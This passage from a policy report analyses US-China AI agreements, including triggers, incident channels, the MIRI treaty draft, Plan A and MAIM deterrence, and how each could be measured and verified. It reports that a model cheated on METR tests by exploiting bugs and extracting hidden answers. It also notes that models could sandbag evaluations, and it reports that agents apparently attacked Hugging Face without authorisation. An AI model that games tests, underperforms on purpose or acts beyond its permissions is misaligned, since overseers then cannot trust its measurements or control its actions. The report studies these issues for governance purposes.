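| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments | A public agenda that both sides share |
| Incident channel | Written statements by both governments | Alert threshold, staffing, any duty to act |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account | A joint text, definitions, a way to check compliance |
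| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remark to reporters | Content, timetable and scope |

China's own account of Shenzhen is more general than the American ones. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's position, not as a joint agreement, and does not mention military decisions, guardrails or the incident channel. Bessent's account may still be accurate, especially as Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, but nobody outside the two governments can check it against a Chinese version.

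Xi's concern about AI predates the Shenzhen meeting. Elmgren and Koh write that he has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Beijing also objects to American restrictions on its access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

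Military contacts have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration had slowed it. In early December the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

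### Bargaining left for the crisis

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche objects in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. As a result, an official might mistake a technical failure for an attack. In a takeoff, a warning would also start negotiations during the crisis without making them any shorter.

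Suppose A crosses the line ten months before it is too late to act, and a cap takes twelve months to negotiate. If B learns of the crossing after four months without a working channel, it has six left. A channel would give B all ten, which is still too few. If the two sides had already drafted terms and tested the equipment, cutting the talks to eight months, B could succeed with the channel but would fail without it. By this reasoning, a hotline alone does little in a takeoff, and IFP's preparations would make it much more useful.

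The warning also depends on work that neither country has finished. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak but would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for good reporting could take too long.

Supporters of modest steps reply that the alternative to a thin agreement is probably no agreement. McGuire, who wanted the talks to lead to limits, said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough to the leader to believe it can catch up. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Three summits between May and November produced no published trigger and no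 duty to act. This fits McGuire's view, but it doesn't show what the two governments would have accepted if either had pressed for more.

It is less clear whether modest steps lead to larger ones soon enough. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the agreement on nuclear accidents eight years later. A takeoff lasting months or a few years would not leave that much time.

Governments sometimes move faster after a shock. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turn towards talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model to the public. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about five weeks later. They had no draft terms to take up, so they agreed to talk, and the incident channel followed only in September. If another shock brings them together, thresholds and checks that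 both sides have already worked through would give them more to sign.

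## Two rival views, restriction now and reliance on deterrence or a lead

Agreed triggers and warning channels let AI development continue until some event calls for a response. Some researchers think governments will notice that event too late, and favor restricting development now. Others doubt that a rival would stop just because it had promised to, and would rather have states deter rivals with threats or stay ahead of them.

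### A ban that starts at once

In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people can do so safely, which could take decades. The team argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

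The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two governments would sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect data centres and update the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a key threshold alone for up to thirty days. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

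The main limits apply to the number of computing operations that go into training a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval, monitoring and inspectors from both countries on site |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

These limits are well below what leading companies already use. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling, and by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train successors on the same scale. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent would have to move them to a monitored facility.

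A ceiling on computing would not work for long by itself. Better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold a year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24, the treaty's ceiling, in a little over four years. Some advances come faster, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone equalled about two years of progress. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. It exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

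Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce such a restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The restriction is probably the hardest part of an agreement to check, since a few people can develop an idea without a large data centre.

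If one member suspected another of cheating, the suspect would have five days to answer. The Council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could attack the facility by cyber or military means, but only in an emergency or after other measures had failed.

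A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and the others can use that year to make sure it cannot build superintelligence. The notice period guards against breakout, in which a state leaves or secretly breaks an agreement to gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues accept that some risk remains as long as AI chips exist. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

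### Why not wait for a trigger

Scher and colleagues would not wait, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. If the trigger is the ability itself, a developer may have already trained the system before anyone notices the ability. Limits on training are then not enough, and governments must also control who runs the system, which takes more intrusive checks. If the system can do much of AI research, it may also find algorithms that make up for limits on chips. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments may start building large secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist yet.

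This argument works best against triggers that depend on what a finished model can do. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty partly avoids the problem because its tests begin during a model's development. Governments can also set a trigger lower as a precaution, but a lower trigger will stop more harmless systems. If they set it far enough below the dangerous level, today's models will already have crossed it when the treaty is signed, and the treaty will work much like MIRI's ban.

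The usual objection to an immediate ban is that no government will accept one without a visible crisis. Scher and colleagues agree that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that policies often lack support until a near miss or a wave of public pressure quickly changes the politics. If so, the ban would also depend on a future event, but nobody has said which one. A conditional promise has the advantage that a government can sign it while still doubting the danger.

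MIRI therefore suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and other countries would join the resulting agreement. The incident channel of 2026 resembles the second stage, though neither government has said whether it will cover training runs. A takeoff could easily begin before the later stages.

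### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a less restrictive deal called Plan A. It tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and the economy grows very fast. The group's earlier scenario ended in human extinction. Its head, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

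Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the power that large data centres use, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. All these chips go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect, using monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

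The two countries set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use these systems, confined to secure data centres, to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch this out for fifty years. Arms-control deals tend to collapse, as New START did. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could support a secret project, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better technology will eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary university hardware, and inspectors could not find them all.

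However, the longer the deal lasts, the more dangerous its collapse would be. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power at the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

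Plan A's remedy is to let each side destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the rival. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other.

Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the Americans would destroy China's in return, and they might already have copied their best models to safety. Each country would still have in storage roughly the chips it had before the deal, and the United States would have about ten times as many of these as China. Retaliation would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth. To be sure of stopping a new race, China would also have to destroy American chip factories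 and robots, and it would lose its own in return.

Forethought would instead begin by freezing the number of chips and letting AI improve slowly through software, because governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. Forethought is not sure that this is safer, since some software methods produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they reach a compromise. There is also no instrument that can detect the start of an AI takeoff the way radar detects a nuclear launch. A Plan A co-author replied that transparency and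 the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better decision procedure if anyone has one.

China might not want the deal either. The critic points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and may not accept one of the most invasive treaties in history to avoid falling behind in AI. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress and the White House are likely to object to the terms that make Plan A attractive to China, which give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment.

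### Moving the condition to the end

Governments that begin with restrictions still need a condition for ending them. For the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of proven success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also need to agree that the methods work, controls on misuse would need to be strong, and a globally monitored project would need to be ready to take over development.

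Finke assumes a similar cap on training. During the five-year first stage of his scheme, the new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the governments cannot agree on the conditions by the end of this stage, they may extend the cap for two years or let it lapse.

The two stages come from the Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer, but Finke reverses their order. The convention's members did research first and accepted binding limits on emissions only later. He thinks AI moves too fast for that, so he proposes that governments accept binding limits first and then research when to loosen them.

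If the evidence is unclear, development continues under a conditional treaty, because someone must first show that the trigger has occurred. Under Finke's scheme it stays capped, at least until the five years are up, because governments must first accept that it is safe to go faster.

Safety is no easier to measure than danger. Finke considers lifting the cap if few AI incidents occur, but a state that wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents. Few incidents under the cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it. But governments that miss a trigger may have no time left to act, while those that fail to see that AI has become safe go without its benefits for longer and give their companies more reason to cheat.

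The two plans also differ in what happens if the governments disagree. Finke's cap lapses unless they extend it, so a state that wants to race again only has to reject every proposal. Under MIRI's draft, the basic restrictions continue until the United States and China both agree to change them, and a state that wants to resume alone must go through the 12-month withdrawal.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

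In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to break a promise to halt AI development, whether the halt starts now or once a test finds a dangerous ability, and they think such treaties need the threat of force. Armed forces want those dangerous abilities, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears that the project will let the rival dominate other countries or will escape human control. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

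The attacks could escalate, starting with spying on developers. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt training so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply could follow, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a developer could protect itself by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

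MAIM is conditional, because a state attacks only if a rival nears dominance. In the example of states A and B, the trigger is B's belief that A's project is an unacceptable risk. B alone decides when the risk is unacceptable, and it can respond with any step on the escalation ladder. A cannot be sure what will provoke B or how severe the response will be.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence needs clear red lines that the other side can monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of cyber ability. It also argues that security at the main projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage the projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than those who proposed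 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) admit.

Poor visibility could also lead to an early attack. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. A state that fears permanent subordination may therefore strike well before that moment rather than risk acting too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes limiting this danger by having the powers make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres far from cities. Inspections could show which sites only run consumer services, and AI inspectors might one day report, without revealing a site's secrets, whether it is training a dangerous model.

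*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and someone will always be unaware of it. Better chips and algorithms would probably make the standoff temporary. If it did last, each side might want AI that strongly favours its own country while policing the other's, which could make the systems more prone to seek power. The paper also notes that a race without MAIM would raise the risk of war.

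Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could stabilise these threats. This fairly answers the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but by itself it does not tell a state how to recognise when to act.

The measures also weaken one of MAIM's attractions. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states can avoid lengthy treaty negotiations because they only need to recognise their situation, but inspections, shared off-switches and a promise not to fortify data centres all require talks. Governments would need to set up much of the same verification in advance for a conditional agreement. The threat of sabotage could still support such an agreement, because it would give a state some leverage to demand inspections and a way to punish a broken promise.

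Others want to reduce states' fears without threatening anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger on the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to reduce the danger through resilience, without disrupting American progress. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader.

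### Keeping a lead

Most supporters of a lead begin with what would happen if only one side stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, and they say their treaty would give up the American lead. Supporters also care who wins. Forethought, which is sympathetic to Plan A, worries that the plan would let China nearly catch up in computing power and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and China gained a decisive advantage, Forethought thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. Some who want more caution, such as Amodei, also want a lead.

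American officials mostly spoke in these terms in 2026. In April, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". President Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" in November fits this pattern, though his talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi leaves some room for shared limits.

A bid for a very large lead could provoke the attacks that MAIM predicts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that satellites could easily spot such a site and that China would not wait for it to succeed. A smaller lead would alarm rivals less but also give the leader less time.

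Beijing may not be racing the United States to build AGI. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified at the April hearing, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI throughout the economy. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat with less risk of losing, though Chinese companies may have other goals. But Beijing would also have less reason to accept foreign inspectors in exchange for a halt to AGI development.

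## Whether a trigger can be defined and seen in time

In arguing against waiting, MIRI assumes that governments will notice the danger too late. Whether they do depends on what they watch. They could base a trigger on the computing power used to train a model, the model's test scores, the share of AI research that AI systems do, the speed of AI progress, or serious incidents.

| Trigger | Who can see it | When it fires | How a developer could avoid or hide it |
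|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders see the data centre but not what runs in it | Before or during training | Split training across runs or sites; rely on better algorithms |
| Test scores | Anyone, for a released model; only the developer and its guests, for an internal one | Once a model exists to test | Delay the test; let the model underperform |
| AI's share of AI research | The developer | Possibly well before full automation | Reclassify work; keep a person nominally in charge |
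| Measured acceleration | The developer, and evaluators who can see unreleased models | After several models have followed the faster trend | Leave out unreleased models; choose a convenient baseline |
| Serious incident | Sometimes the victim first | After something has gone wrong | Keep internal incidents secret; blame something else |

Companies and evaluators published enough in 2026 to check which of these triggers would have fired that year and who outside the companies could have known.

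### Computing power

Compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer has to gather the chips before training begins. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres from satellite and permit data. A site that can perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second would need about 29 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, so an observer who knows a site's capacity can work out how soon it could cross the threshold. The observer still can't tell whether the site is training one large model or answering customers' questions.

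OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

A compute trigger set at 10^25 operations would have fired well before 2026. A higher one would fire increasingly late, because as algorithms improve, models can become dangerous with less compute. Compute therefore works better for identifying which models need testing, which is how the Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses it.

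### Test scores

Test scores are closer to what governments worry about, but they can be hard to measure reliably. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

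Suppose that A and B had agreed to act once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, a working week.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Past 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but very uncertain |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts | Yes |

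At one doubling every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. A and B could write the scoring rule into their agreement, but someone would still have to decide for each attempt whether the model had cheated.

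The measurement is noisy even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR can't tell how far a model's ability goes without enough tasks that it fails. Other tests have the same problem. Stanford HAI found that models reach the top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years.

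METR added much longer tasks to its suite in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the 40-hour trigger had probably fired by then. But METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons mostly measure work that a computer can check, but research also takes judgement.

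Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a trigger based on benchmark scores would fire too early. That is safer than firing too late, but it would give a sceptical government a good reason to refuse to act.

A treaty would also give developers a reason to want low scores. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

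### How much of the research AI does

A and B's original trigger was that AI systems do more than half of either side's frontier AI research. Anthropic has published the closest thing to a measurement of that share, using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works alone.

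Anthropic used its own models to rate its work records, including Slack messages, on the scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI led or collaborated in more than 90%. A and B's trigger would therefore have fired if level 3 counts as AI "doing" the research, but not if only level 4 does.

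OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' work in mid-August at 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 76% of the total. Agents overtook people on this measure around June. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

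In the same post, OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result. If A and B had used the phrase as their trigger, OpenAI would have decided whether it had been met.

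The timing is also uncertain. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass half in February 2027. If the share follows an S-curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it passed half in October 2026.

A company near the line could require a person to approve each step, which would move work from level 4 to level 3 without slowing it much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the capital share of spending on AI research. If AI replaces researchers, more of the budget should go to computing and less to salaries. Auditors could check the split in a company's accounts, although the capital share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

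Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release, which *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes as patchy. Anthropic plans to change this by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thinks other companies could reproduce its index. However, Anthropic faced no consequences when its figure reached 26%, and a company about to sell shares may even want its AI development to look fast. If a high figure brought a cap on training, the same company would have a strong reason to report a low one.

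### Acceleration inside one company

Governments could measure whether AI progress has sped up, rather than who does the research. METR tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

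The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. A trigger based on training compute would have missed it.

If A and B had agreed to act when the pace of AI progress doubled, they would now be arguing about whether it had. Anthropic's benchmark index gives a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

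METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline years. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect, saying the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

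Outsiders could not have seen the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is real, but concedes that Anthropic's public models alone show a jump with Mythos and otherwise no clear change of pace. This may be why Epoch AI still saw no acceleration in August. Anthropic had finished training one of the unreleased models in July, and a rival government that relied on public releases would have been several months behind.

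The panel of experts that MacAskill proposes might not have done better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The outside check also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, which is almost as long as task length takes to double. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the evidence, Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development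 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's previous report, in February, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most autonomy tests had become too easy for the company's models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

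Even METR's November findings are hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

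This problem would be worse between two rival states, A and B. To prove to B that its research had not sped up, A might have to show B how that research works. If it had sped up, that information would help B catch up. B would probably have to trust an evaluator that both sides accept, and that evaluator might be limited in the same way as METR, which had only the access that Anthropic chose to give it.

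### Incidents

People outside a company sometimes notice an incident before the company understands it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably done it, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). If A and B had agreed to count attacks by a developer's own agents, an incident trigger would have fired that month.

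That would have told B that OpenAI had lost control of some agents, but not how fast OpenAI's research was moving. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, B would have had to rely on OpenAI to report the problem. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but this reporting is voluntary.

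A trigger's effect also depends on which systems it covers, and one that stops a single model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

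### False alarms

Suppose a test catches 90% of real crossings of a dangerous threshold and gives a false alarm in 5% of other cases. Suppose also that governments think there is a 5% chance of a real crossing each time the test is run. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would involve a real crossing, and the test would catch 45 of them. It would also give a false alarm in about 47 of the other 950, so only about half of the alarms would be real.

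Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If A and B together run one test of this kind each month, the results are independent, and no crossing happens all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. They would average 0.6 false alarms a year, and if each one set off the 90-day cap in their agreement, they would spend an average of 54 days a year under unnecessary caps.

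States could require a second independent test before acting. Both tests would fire in 81% of real crossings and in only 0.25% of other cases, so about 94% of confirmed alarms would be real, and the chance of a false one over the year would fall to 3%. But states would miss 19% of real crossings instead of 10%, and they would have to wait for the second test before responding. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A model that cheats on one test will probably cheat on the other, and two tests built from similar tasks may overestimate its abilities in the same way.

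The right rule for responding to alarms also changes as AI advances. If the chance of a real crossing rises from 5% to 20%, a single alarm from the same test is correct 82% of the time. States can deal with this by making the first response a mild one, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does with its audits.

Negotiators would also have to decide how sure the body that declares the trigger must be that a threshold has been crossed. METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. A body that can declare the trigger when a crossing is plausible will act earlier than one that must find a crossing more likely than not, but it will also be wrong more often.

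### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Negotiators can choose the number that triggers a response, but nobody knows the point at which AI development becomes dangerous. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have used experiments about climate change to study how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. In their game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to give towards avoiding a disaster. If the total reaches a threshold, they all avoid the disaster, and if it falls short, they all suffer a loss.

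Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared groups that knew the threshold with groups that did not. Cooperation was almost certain to succeed when players knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be, but it collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Ten players can each give up to 10 units, and each loses 30 if the total falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is 50 and the other nine have given 5 each, the tenth player will give 5 to avoid losing 30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Each extra unit then lowers the chance of falling short by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 units to the player who gives it and 3 to the group. Because the player gives up 1 unit to gain 0.3, each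 player does best by giving nothing, even though the group would be better off if everyone gave.

If the threshold could be any of 20 numbers, each unit given within that range would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That is worth 1.5 to the giver, so giving is worthwhile again. The dividing line in this example is a range of 30. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a dividing line in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better science could therefore make cooperation possible even if some uncertainty remained.

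When the threshold was uncertain, players also pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged, whereas the three amounts were closely related when players knew the threshold. Related experiments found that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the probabilities, as governments do not with AI. Groups coped better when their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden fairly, which is some support for settling promises in advance.

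A state that keeps developing AI while its rival pauses may gain a decisive lead, which makes cooperation harder than in the laboratory game, where nobody could use the money they held back to dominate the others. Other differences make cooperation easier, since there are only two main states in AI, and they can talk for years and inspect each other.

An agreed trigger might help A and B because each would know the level at which the other has promised to stop, even if neither knows where the danger starts. But if B suspects that the real danger begins much later, it has the same reason to go slightly past the agreed level as a player has to give slightly less. Measurements as uncertain as those of 2026 would make that easier. If they put the speed-up anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 times, B could claim that it had not yet reached a trigger set at two.

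## Whether verification can be in place before it is needed

Once A and B agree that they have reached the trigger, each has seven days to cap its training, and each will want proof that the other has done so. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, quote his answer and explain why governments can't simply copy nuclear inspections. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has spent it answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors also set their schedule by how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium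 for one bomb, and nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI.

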